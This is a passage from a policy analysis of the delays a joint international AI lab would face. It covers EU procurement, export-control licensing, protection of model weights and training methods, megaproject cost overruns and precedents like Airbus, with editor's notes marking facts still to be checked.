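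Fairness is especially important in a joint project. If France pays for a machine in Germany, it will want to know that German suppliers had no special advantage. In JUPITER's tender, technical quality and lifetime cost each had a weight of 50, services 12, and "EU added value and collaboration" 16. Members could see before anyone bid how much industrial policy would count, which is better than having to debate it after the award.

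The European Court of Auditors examines EuroHPC every year together with the EU's other joint undertakings. It approved the 2024 accounts and payments of all 11, according to ERA Portal Austria's *ECA report gives green light to Joint Undertakings* (2025). A year earlier it had also approved the accounts, but found that some joint undertakings had built up unused EU money because their projects were late, and that errors in declared staff and equipment costs persisted (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Those findings concern the joint undertakings as a group, so they are only weak evidence about EuroHPC's own delays. Approved accounts also don't rule out slow buying, since an auditor can approve every payment for a machine that arrives late.

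### Faster ways to buy computing

Running a new tender as long as JUPITER's for each purchase would add 8½ months each time, more than doubling the eight months from order to release in the earlier cluster example. With a framework contract, the lab could order new machines for several years after a single tender. EU law normally limits national authorities' frameworks to four years, while the gigafactory contracts should run for six and a half.

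Technology changes a good deal in that time, so the contract also has to cover chips that don't exist yet. The gigafactory tender does this by pricing performance instead of a particular chip. For later orders, EuroHPC will update the original price *P* per unit of performance with the formula

0.8 × *P* × (change in inflation index) × (change in computing price index) + 0.2 × *P*.

The computing index follows what cloud companies charge for three leading types of AI chip. If inflation is zero and cloud prices halve, the public price falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of the original. If inflation is zero and cloud prices fall by 90%, the public price falls only to 28% of the original, almost three times the 10% it would reach if it fully followed the market. EuroHPC gets newer chips without a new tender, but could overpay if prices fall quickly. A joint lab could reduce this risk by shrinking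 the 20% not tied to cloud prices or keeping the right to buy elsewhere.

An option works similarly for a lab that wants to own its machines. The supplier commits to an extra delivery at an agreed price or pricing formula, and the buyer decides later whether to take it. JUPITER's tender included an option of up to €20 million for changes that would save at least as much in running costs. An AI lab could use an option to double a cluster or replace its chips after a year, if the original notice described the option clearly enough.

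A lab can also buy computing as a service, as EuroHPC is doing with the gigafactories. The lab doesn't have to design a building or maintain the machines, and if the operator already has spare capacity, work can start soon after the contract is signed. The gigafactories will be slower because most of their capacity doesn't exist yet. The public buyers are in effect promising future demand so that investors will pay to build it. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as a risky way to pursue technological independence.

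Renting time also gives a lab less control over large training runs. Between 40% and 50% of the time in the first gigafactory contracts is for ready-made AI services, mostly for public administrations and small companies. The rest is suitable for training, but other customers will be using the same machines. If a public body needs one large block of chips, the operator must make its best efforts to provide it, and the two sides have to agree on the details. A joint lab should insist on a firm right to a block of a stated size by a stated date, because it can't plan a three-month run around the capacity other customers leave free.

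<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the minimum periods and exemptions in EU procurement law, the Isambard-AI dates and figures, xAI's Memphis construction time, the February 2025 gigafactory announcement or Nvidia's delivery dates. These come from the remit and general knowledge and need checking. The Court of Auditors' chapter on EuroHPC was not supplied, so its specific findings on EuroHPC are missing. -->

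## Secrecy and limits on sharing technology

A joint lab's staff still need permission to share what they know, even once the lab has its computers. An export licence is a government's permission to send something abroad, and it can cover drawings, data and advice as well as goods. Nationality rules limit what citizens of particular countries may see, wherever they work. A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may handle secrets. Some projects also divide their staff into compartments, groups that may not share results with one another even if everyone has a clearance.

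### One technical exchange under US arms-export rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover explanations of technology on the US list of military technology, as well as the hardware itself. If a spacecraft's docking system is on the list, for example, the regulations apply when an engineer at an American company explains to a European engineer how the system handles a fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) sets out the procedure.

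The company registers with the State Department and renews its registration every year. It then works out whether the system falls under the arms rules or under the Commerce Department's rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. If it can't tell, it can ask the State Department to decide. Next, it files a technical assistance agreement, the form of approval for sharing data and advice. State Department officials check that the file is complete and consider whether the exchange fits US foreign policy. They can also investigate the European company and ask the Defense Department to assess the technology. Some cases also go to Congress, and the State Department can't approve them until the review period ends.

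The State Department then approves the agreement, approves it with conditions, returns it for correction or denies it. An agreement can last ten years, which suits a project whose technology changes slowly. But any hardware needs its own licence, and the engineers need an amendment before they can discuss anything the agreement doesn't cover.

| Procedure | Official time |
|---|---|
| US arms-export licences, around 2012 | 17–20 days on average |
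| US arms-export licences, three years to September 2025 | 43 days on average |
| The same, for South Korea | 39 days on average |
| US arms-export licences for Australia, Britain and Canada | Limit of 30 days for projects under government agreements "to the extent practicable", otherwise 45 |
| US Commerce Department licences, 2025 | 62 days on average |
| British standard export licences, early 2026 | 55–66% within 20 working days, depending on the filing system |

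The older American figures come from the State Department's monthly statistics. A senior official gave the newer ones at a public event, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025). The time limits are in the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for trade rules. The British figures, from the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026), illustrate how each member of a joint project can add its own wait.

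The Commerce Department's average licence review time, reported in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, probably understates the wait for advanced chips. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey from early 2026, 56% of exporters reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 firms, mostly chip companies that sell to China, gave substantive answers, and dissatisfied firms may have been more likely to reply. Respondents reported particularly long delays for "deemed exports", in which a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. An American lab with foreign researchers could need many deemed-export licences.

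A 43-day wait is a small delay in developing a fighter aircraft but a large one in developing an AI model. If a lab's research went beyond what its agreement covered three times, and work stopped for 43 days each time while the agreement was amended, the lab would lose 129 days. That is more than half of the eight months from order to release in the earlier cluster example.

### The Space Station and its successor

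The Space Station's partners avoided most of this at first. NASA had no formal export-control policy when the partnership began in 1988, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. The governments' agreements let civil servants at the space agencies exchange data and goods. André Farand, an export-control specialist at ESA, told SpaceNews that this worked without trouble for 15 years.

In 2004, ESA began receiving technical assistance agreements to sign for its Columbus laboratory. Each American company wrote its own, and the terms were often very restrictive. Some agreements covered only Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, so ESA's station staff couldn't have discussed the material with their headquarters in Paris or with a Spanish colleague. Even a change of address could take months to approve. ESA refused to sign some agreements because they would have overridden its immunity from certain US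 laws.

By 2007 the dispute was affecting preparations for Europe's first automated cargo ship. Contractors made up most of the station's operations workforce, and those without signed agreements couldn't join technical discussions with their European counterparts. The International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force (2007) called the restrictions a "threat" to the station's safe operation and asked for an exemption by that summer. SpaceNews also reported its warning of delays and possible loss of hardware. NASA's fallback was to train with its own civil servants, who were exempt.

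The cargo ship docked safely in April 2008. Farand knew of no case in which ESA's refusal to sign had substantially held up a major part of the station. The rules evidently wasted much effort, but they delayed the station far less than the late Zvezda module did.

US reforms that began in 2009 moved some of the station's technology from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's rules and gave it its own category. This simplified exchanges, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Partnerships with International Space Agencies for the Artemis Campaign* (2023). A licence exception covering the station was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

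Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, had no such category when the inspectors reported. Two parts of its Orion spacecraft fell under the Commerce rules when separate, but under the arms rules once engineers joined them. In 2019, NASA asked which rules covered a module of its planned lunar station, but it withdrew the question two years later, partly because the design had changed. An AI lab would face this problem constantly, since it could easily replace a model before officials had decided which rules covered it.

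Bringing a partner's astronaut into the programme took up to eight months, and NASA had to ask foreign partners to leave some meetings because their authorisations weren't ready. Japan chose not to send an astronaut to Houston to prepare for the lunar station because the astronaut wouldn't have had access to NASA's systems. The US government has since eased some of its export controls. *US Relaxing Space Export Controls* (Zhang, 2024) reported new exemptions that would let NASA transfer certain technologies to partners faster.

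NASA handled export controls better on the James Webb Space Telescope, under similar rules. The telescope's managers set up a specialist export-control team early and met their European partners every year to discuss upcoming problems, which helped them get authorisations sooner. A joint AI lab could do the same cheaply.

### The F-35

The F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with eight partner countries, needed many more permissions. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) counted more than 400 export authorisations and amendments in one early phase, and the project's managers expected the next phase to need over 1,000. One partner complained that some of its companies couldn't get licences in time to bid for work. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it had never excluded a foreign supplier for fear of licensing delays.

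The State Department tried to speed up approvals with an umbrella licence, under which it would clear routine exchanges between listed companies in about five days. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), only 3 of the 46 eligible American companies had used it. Many of the others preferred ordinary licences because the umbrella licence required expensive record-keeping and data security. An exemption that let companies send technical data to possible bidders was more popular, with 350 approved requests.

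Officials also began discussing draft applications with companies before the companies filed them. These talks could take up to six months but usually shortened the formal review. Official processing times can therefore leave out most of the wait.

The umbrella licence covered only unclassified, low-technology items. A similar licence would do little to help an AI lab, because the most important exchanges, about how to train a better model, are also the most sensitive.

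### Delay and exclusion

Most licence applications eventually succeed. Of nearly 3,000 applications for South Korea over three years, the State Department approved about 82% and denied three. It returned almost all the others because they were incomplete or it needed more information.

Since 2011, US law has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China or Chinese companies without special approval. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Compliance with Federal Export Control Laws* (2023) describes some continuing contact, with joint work on glaciers and the measurement of the Earth, and a limited exchange of information to keep Mars missions safe. But China has no part in the International Space Station and has built its own station.

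A project can plan around slow approvals by applying early, but if people are excluded, it must replace them or do without. The June 2026 ban on foreign access to Fable 5 applied even to allies. A similar order against a joint lab on American soil could remove much of its staff during a training run. The lab's founding agreement would have to rule out such an order, or at least guarantee a notice period.

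### What an AI lab would have to protect

| Asset | How it could escape | Who might be refused access | Main cost of protecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the files | Outside partners, and members with weak computer security | Slower access and fewer places to run the model |
| Training methods | Someone describes them to an outsider or changes jobs | Staff without clearance, or from rival countries | Less discussion inside the lab |
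| Advanced chips | A buyer resells them or rents them out | Countries under export controls | Licences before the cluster opens |

US rules on chip exports change often. In 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that the previous administration had published that January. That rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The United States also reached agreements that would let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced chips under security conditions. Smuggling makes a general relaxation of the rules less likely. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. A joint project with members outside the usual alliances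 would therefore need to settle its chip supply before choosing a site.

In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND thought the highest level was years away and would require help from national security agencies. In 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protection when it released Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

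Such limits work because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the connection to the outside carries only one megabyte a second, copying the model takes

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 23 days.

Limiting how fast data can leave a computing site gives security staff time to notice an attempt to copy the model, while researchers inside can still use the model and talk about it freely. Splitting one training run among several countries' computers would make it much harder to protect this way, because large amounts of data would have to pass between the sites.

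Training methods are harder to protect without slowing the work. A researcher can remember an important idea and explain it in a few minutes, so the lab can only limit how many people hear it. If a lab divides 200 researchers into four compartments of 50, the number of pairs who can talk freely falls from 19,900 to 4,900. A spy in one compartment learns only a quarter of the secrets, if they are evenly divided. But a failed training run may have causes in the data, the software and the chips at once, and the people who understand each may not be allowed to discuss the problem with one another.

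The lab could compartmentalise only its most valuable methods and leave everyday debugging open to all cleared staff. This would preserve most of its speed, provided managers resisted classifying everything. Secrecy also loses its value quickly in AI, because other labs often find the same method within months.

Distillation lets outsiders copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without getting into the lab. US officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models. Security clearances and compartments don't prevent distillation. A lab can look for suspicious customers and limit how much each one uses the model. These measures restrict access after release and needn't delay development.

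### Do more members mean more leaks?

Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a security drawback of a joint project. If each member independently has a 3% chance of leaking an important secret in a given year, a project with one member has a 3% risk and a project with nine has a risk of

1 − 0.97<sup>9</sup> ≈ 24%.

This argument assumes that every member holds every secret. It also compares a joint project with a single government, but the realistic alternative may be a private company that employs people from dozens of countries. Forethought thinks government involvement could make a joint project more secure than a company.

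Keeping everything at one secure site would mean fewer copies to guard. Staff from different countries have shared sites before. British scientists, for example, worked in America's wartime nuclear laboratories, although a US law ended that cooperation in 1946. The F-35 programme office also housed staff from partner countries, who could use its database of unclassified documents, but some material was open only to Americans. A single site can protect model weights well, but it protects training methods less well because visiting staff eventually go home with what they have learned.

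Shared security clearance has stronger precedents. NATO members vet their own citizens to shared standards and accept one another's clearances for access to NATO secrets. Forethought would build its project around the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because these countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. US arms rules also contain exemptions for Canada and for approved users in Britain and Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service.

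These arrangements don't fit every proposed membership. Four of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal are outside the Five Eyes. Germany and the Netherlands belong to NATO, but Japan and South Korea belong to neither alliance and would need new agreements. All seven of EFAI's founding states are in NATO, which would help if its open research ever became secret. A clearance also doesn't entitle anyone to see everything. Even to share information with close allies, the F-35 programme had needed six exceptions to US disclosure policy by January 2006. A committee normally tried to agree on each exception within ten days and could negotiate for up to 20 more days if a member objected.

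Members could also share in a model's use and revenue without seeing its weights. Companies already commonly sell access to models over the internet while keeping the weights to themselves. Utilities likewise buy enriched uranium without learning how URENCO's centrifuges work. This arrangement is the easiest to keep secure and would spare most members' staff the wait for clearances. But it gives members little protection if the host government cuts them off, as Anthropic's foreign partners discovered.

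Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and splitting them among the founders, if this is technically feasible, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, a thief would need the parts held by six. If each founder independently had a 3% chance of losing its part, the chance of six or more losing theirs would be less than one in ten million. This calculation covers only stored weights. While the model is training or answering questions, the computers normally have to work with the unlocked weights, so a thief with access to those computers wouldn't need the founders' parts. No joint project has yet run a frontier model this way. The founders would also have to agree once on conditions for using the model, because voting every time the staff needed to unlock it would bring back the delays of waiting for approval.

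<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the 2011 law on NASA and China, the cargo ship's docking in April 2008, RAND's security levels, Anthropic's 2025 security measures, the AI Diffusion Rule's treatment of model weights, the US accusations of distillation, NATO clearances, URENCO's customers or the 1946 law. These come from the remit and general knowledge and need checking. The page labelled "GAO" for older licence times is the State Department's own statistics, so the text names the State Department. -->

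## Repeatable and one-off engineering

ITER is building a reactor that nobody has built before, whereas an AI lab installs thousands of identical processors. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor who has studied large projects for decades, argues that projects built from repeated standard units go much better than one-off designs. If he is right, some of ITER's slowness comes from its one-off engineering, and an AI lab wouldn't have that problem.

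### Overruns by type of project

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types, from a database of more than 16,000 projects. Each project's cost ratio is its actual cost divided by the estimate at the final investment decision, after removing inflation, so a ratio of 1.52 means an overrun of 52%. The table shows about half of the types.

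| Type | Projects | Mean overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
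| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors class the first four types as "modular natives", meaning that their basic unit, such as a solar cell or a length of pipe, was modular from the start. These projects overran by 12% on average, compared with 54% for the others. A separate study of energy projects also found that nuclear power was the riskiest and solar the least risky, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025).

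Few projects of any type go to plan. Dan Gardner, who co-wrote a popular book with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half finish on budget, and only about 8.5% finish both on budget and on time. About 0.5% meet both targets and deliver the benefits they promised, according to Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). Figures on delay by project type are harder to find, but energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes the book's figure for nuclear plants, which is 65% over schedule.

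### Why repetition helps

People often get things wrong the first time, but a builder who repeats the same unit can learn from the early ones. In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes a programme in Nepal that he helped plan. It built 20,000 schools and classrooms from a few standard designs and finished years early.

The owner can also use the first units while builders work on the rest, whereas a nuclear reactor produces no electricity until it is finished. Tesla designed its battery factory in Nevada as 21 blocks, started construction in late 2014, and was making products in the first finished part within a year.

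Finally, a fault may affect only one unit. The satellite company Planet Labs lost 26 small satellites when a rocket exploded in 2014, but it soon replaced them, with little effect on its business. But when ITER found cracks in its cooling pipes, it had to lift out a module of more than 1,000 tonnes and take it apart.

Factory-made parts aren't enough by themselves. Four American reactors, two in Georgia and two in South Carolina, used a new design with factory-made sections. The factories delivered late, the builders lacked experience, and in 2017 the South Carolina owner abandoned its two half-finished reactors. The benefits seem to come from making a unit many times, which nobody had yet done with these sections.

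### Heavy-tailed overruns

Average overruns can hide a small number of disasters. Suppose ten standardised projects and ten one-off projects each have a budget of €100 million. Each standardised project costs €112 million. Nine of the one-off projects cost €105 million each, and the tenth costs €595 million. The average overruns are 12% and 54%, as in Flyvbjerg's data, but a manager who had seen only the first nine one-off projects would think a 5% reserve was enough.

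Real IT projects look similar. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 18% of them exceed their budgets by more than 50%, and the average overrun among those is 447%. The mean overrun for all IT projects is 73%, so the other 82% must have come in roughly 10% under budget on average.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the largest overruns with a Pareto distribution. Among projects that exceed some high cost ratio, the share that exceeds *r* times that ratio is

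*r*<sup>−α</sup>.

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The estimated α is 2.63 for modular projects and 0.97 for the others. Among projects above a given cost ratio in the tail, 16% of the modular ones exceed twice that ratio, compared with 51% of the others. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, so the average cost ratio of past projects is a poor guide to the next project's.

### Criticisms of the data and the explanation

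The comparison of modular projects with the rest is weaker than its sample size suggests. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure modularity. After seeing project types ranked by overrun, they classed the four with the lowest overruns as modular. Pipelines make up 71% of the modular group, but they overran by almost exactly as much as roads, which were classed as non-modular.

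IT projects make up more than half of the non-modular group. Without them, the average overrun falls from 54% to 33%. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), also from Flyvbjerg's team, finds that IT is the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or less. The α of 0.97 for all non-modular projects therefore probably reflects IT more than bridges or dams. Even so, 33% is well above the 12% for modular projects, and the gap between solar farms and nuclear plants is too large to be a result of how the projects were classified.

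Size could explain some of that gap. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* summarises research in which smaller types of power project had smaller overruns, from dams averaging 1,865 megawatts down to solar plants averaging 39. If small size matters more than repetition, using identical racks would do less to limit overruns at a huge AI data centre than might be expected.

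*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that the way governments choose projects can also produce overruns. Suppose two projects will each cost €100 million, but one is estimated at €80 million and the other at €120 million. The estimates are right on average, but the government builds the project that looks cheaper, which then overruns by 25%. The effect grows as estimates become less certain, so one-off projects, which are harder to estimate, would overrun more even if their forecasters were honest and their builders competent.

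The fiercest criticism concerns Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport projects, which blamed overruns on optimism and deception. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call this a false choice. They also object that the sample was unrepresentative, relied heavily on other people's data and measured overruns from too early a budget. They would measure overruns from the budget when contracts are signed, which usually gives a smaller figure.

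In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply that a budget drawn up after the decision to build can't show whether the decision was well informed. They agree that the sample is unrepresentative but think it makes projects look better than they are, because well-run organisations are more likely to keep and share good records. They defend combining data from several studies as normal practice. They also point out that 95% of the projects in one of Love's samples overran, compared with 86% in theirs.

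Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui answered in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019) that the conclusions rest on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues complained in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that their critics had ignored 13 alleged statistical errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also rejected Ika's study of 161 projects because it relied on supervisors' memories of how well their projects had gone.

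Flyvbjerg's side has the better argument about budgets but a weaker answer on access to the data. *Forecast errors and welfare conclusions based on the Flyvbjerg database* describes the database as "not freely accessible", and Flyvbjerg says many owners supply figures only if they are kept confidential. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the results. But the dispute is mostly about why forecasts go wrong and does little to undermine the ranking of project types.

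The main limitation of this evidence for a joint AI project is that overruns measure the accuracy of forecasts, not the speed of work. Electricity transmission has the second-lowest overruns in the table, yet *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026) reports that grid infrastructure can take 5 to 15 years, compared with one to three for a data centre. Flyvbjerg's measure starts at the final investment decision, so it excludes any earlier years of planning and permitting.

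### Where AI training fits

Flyvbjerg says server farms scale well, but his database has no category for data centres, so their placement below is a judgement.

| Part of the project | Does it repeat? | Can the lab use it in stages? | What can one fault stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and racks | Yes | Yes | One rack, or a whole training run that uses it |
| Halls and cooling | Mostly | Yes, hall by hall | One hall |
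| On-site turbines and batteries | Yes | Yes | Part of the power supply |
| Grid connection | The equipment does, but each site differs | Sometimes, if the utility offers a smaller supply first | The whole site |
| Large training run | Partly, from one run to the next | Staff can test intermediate versions | The whole run, until staff restart it |
| New training method | No | Staff can try it on small models | Possibly the whole model |

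The buildings and machines are similar to wind farms as engineering projects, but the training run is closer to a large IT project. Thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so one broken chip can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half-hour.

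Labs limit the damage from hardware faults by regularly saving the state of the run, so they can restart from the last checkpoint. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The faults are frequent, but each wastes little time, so the total time lost is fairly predictable.

New methods are less predictable, because a technique that works on small models may fail on a large one. A finished model can also prove unfit for release, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI had a replacement ready 50 days later, much as Planet Labs could replace its satellites. A joint lab that used a whole year's computing on one run would have no replacement if that model failed, so it should keep some capacity for a second.

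A lab that thinks its work has no precedent may also plan badly. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate how unique their project was from one to ten. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The researchers found a similar earlier project for every one of the 59 projects rated seven or higher. The link between ratings and overruns is only a correlation, but a joint lab could easily ask people who have led large training runs how long those took and what went wrong.

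Electricity is now a serious obstacle for private developers too. In *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, Patrizio (2026) reported in July that up to half of the data center capacity planned for 2026 might arrive late. In *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, Martucci (2026) says that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies.

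According to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, while a data centre takes about two years to build. A developer who orders the transformer on the day construction starts will have a finished building without power for five or six months. Developers therefore order power equipment years before they have a customer or final approval. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

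A joint project could do the same only if its council let staff buy such equipment before it voted on the cluster. Some governments would hesitate to pay for a transformer before approving the data centre that would use it, although the worldwide shortage should make an unused transformer fairly easy to resell.

### Separating technical from political delay

The average schedule overrun for nuclear plants, 65%, allows a crude estimate of how much of ITER's delay came from its engineering. ITER's treaty took effect in 2007, and the project later aimed to produce its first plasma in 2018, 11 years after the treaty. A 65% overrun would have moved that date to 2025. Assembly is now due to end in 2035, so an average nuclear overrun accounts for about 7 of the 17 years of delay.

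The pandemic and the extra difficulty of building a machine with no predecessor also account for some of the other ten, so governance probably explains well under ten. The estimate is rough because nuclear delays vary enormously and are partly political themselves.

An AI lab could easily face the same slow votes, disputes over who pays and national claims to jobs, though it wouldn't face the misshapen steel or the cracked pipes. The shared problems would also matter more to an AI lab. Waiting six months for a vote adds about 2% to a 28-year project, but 75% to a model cycle that would otherwise take eight months.

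Comparing national and international projects that use the same technology would give better evidence. National projects can go badly. Japan approved its Monju reactor in 1983 and abandoned it in 2016, after it had reportedly generated electricity for one hour. Flyvbjerg also describes two undersea rail tunnels from the same period. The Channel Tunnel, between Britain and France, overran its construction budget by 80%. Denmark's Great Belt tunnel was much shorter, but it took longer to build and overran its budget by 120%.

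This doesn't show that two countries build better than one. A private company financed the Channel Tunnel, and Denmark had little experience of tunnelling, as Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* points out.

The American TFTR and European JET fusion reactors are a closer match, since both were large experimental machines of the same generation. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982 and JET in June 1983, only six months later. But the governments behind JET had spent about two years arguing over where to put it. In this case, joint ownership delayed the start of the project much more than it slowed construction.

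The supercomputers JUPITER and Isambard-AI show the same pattern with AI chips, since most of JUPITER's 19 extra months came before its contract.

A few pairs can't settle the question, because luck has a large effect on any one project. Suppose luck typically makes one project in a pair take twice as long as the other, and international governance adds 35% to a project's length. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 40 pairs, and there aren't that many pairs of large fusion reactors or particle colliders.

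Dates from within each project would be more useful. For every major decision, researchers would need to know when the staff were ready for it, when the council made it and when work resumed. Organisations usually publish the decision date but seldom record when the staff were ready.

<!-- Editor's note: no supplied page covers the Llama 3 interruptions, the dates of TFTR and JET, or JET's site dispute. These come from general knowledge and need checking. The pages on data-centre delays by Martucci, Patrizio, Mercer and Global Data Center Hub were available only as excerpts. -->

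## Fast joint projects: Airbus, the Human Genome Project and the Quebec Agreement

Some joint projects have moved faster than ITER. France and West Germany had a new airliner flying 41 months after they agreed to build it. Laboratories in six countries produced most of a draft of the human genome in about 15 months. British scientists joined the American atomic bomb project within four months of a 1943 agreement between the two governments. All three also had slower parts, which people who cite them as models tend to leave out.

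### Airbus Industrie

In September 1967, France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop a large airliner together. Britain withdrew in April 1969, and France and West Germany signed a firm agreement seven weeks later. French and German companies formed Airbus Industrie in December 1970. Its first aircraft, the A300, flew in October 1972 and entered service with Air France in May 1974.

Airbus Industrie used a French legal form that lets companies run part of their business jointly while staying separate. The small consortium coordinated the design and dealt with the airlines, so customers had a single seller and engineers had one place to settle technical questions. The companies that owned it did most of the work, with loans from their own governments.

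Roger Béteille, the technical director, divided the A300 among the companies early, according to what each did well. The French made the cockpit section and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, and the Germans made most of the fuselage. The British company Hawker Siddeley made the wings, staying on as a supplier after its government left the project. The companies kept roughly the same sections on later models, so they didn't have to bargain over the whole aircraft each time. Airbus gave each major section to one company, whereas ITER's members split even the vacuum vessel between them.

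American companies were building similar airliners at about the same time, and both sides of the Cold War were developing supersonic ones.

| Aircraft | Who built it | Months from launch to first flight | Months from launch to passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | One American company | 34 | 45 |
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 | One American company | 30 | 42 |
| Airbus A300 | French–German consortium | 41 | 60 |
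| Tupolev Tu-144 (supersonic) | Soviet Union | 65 | 171 |
| Concorde (supersonic) | Britain and France | 75 | 158 |

The A300 took over a third longer than the DC-10 to reach each stage. McDonnell Douglas had more experience with jet airliners, so the joint structure may not explain the whole gap. If a joint AI lab were slower than a company by the same proportion, a model that takes a company eight months would take the lab about 11, well under the 15 months calculated earlier for a project whose council meets every six months.

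The division by country became expensive with the A380, a much larger aircraft. Airbus had been a single company since 2001, but its factories still used different methods. The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006) reports that engineers in Germany refused to switch from an older, two-dimensional design program to a new one. When production began in mid-2004, some wires were too short to connect the main fuselage to the nose, and others were too thick to bend as designed. Fitting the wiring should have taken two months but was going to take nearly six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall*.

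Airbus had to fly assembled A380s from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers ripped out the wiring and replaced it by hand. CNN Money's *Big plane, big problems* (2007) reported that another 20 aircraft still needed this rewiring. The delays cost more than $6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* reports that the number of A380s Airbus had to sell to break even rose from 250 to 420. In May 2008, almost two years after the recovery programme began, EADS again cut planned deliveries for the following year, from 25 to 21 (*A380 production ramp-up revisited*, 2008).

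Christian Streiff, who briefly ran Airbus in 2006, partly blamed the A380's wiring problems on the company's incomplete integration across four countries, according to AviationPros' *A380's Wiring Fix for Just One Plane, Not Whole Fleet*. Aviation Strategy reports that Airbus also had to delay announcing a French executive's appointment until it found a prominent German to balance it. Companies without several governments behind them can have similar problems. Boeing delivered its first 787 more than three years late, after giving much of the work to outside suppliers.

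An AI lab would make the equivalent mistake if it let each site prepare data or write training code with its own tools. Staff might not notice the mismatch until they combined the pieces for a large run, when fixing it would cost the most.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The United States began it in October 1990, with completion planned for 2005. *The international Human Genome Project (HGP) and China’s contribution* dates the entry of Britain, France, Germany and Japan to a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, though some had funded related research for years. China joined in 1999.

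The Human Genome Project had no founding treaty or common budget, and each country's funders paid their own laboratories. It had three managers, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (Morgan, 2011): Francis Collins and Ari Patrinos from two US government agencies, and Morgan himself from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the Trust and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) together paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Five large centres, four American and one British, produced most of the sequence.

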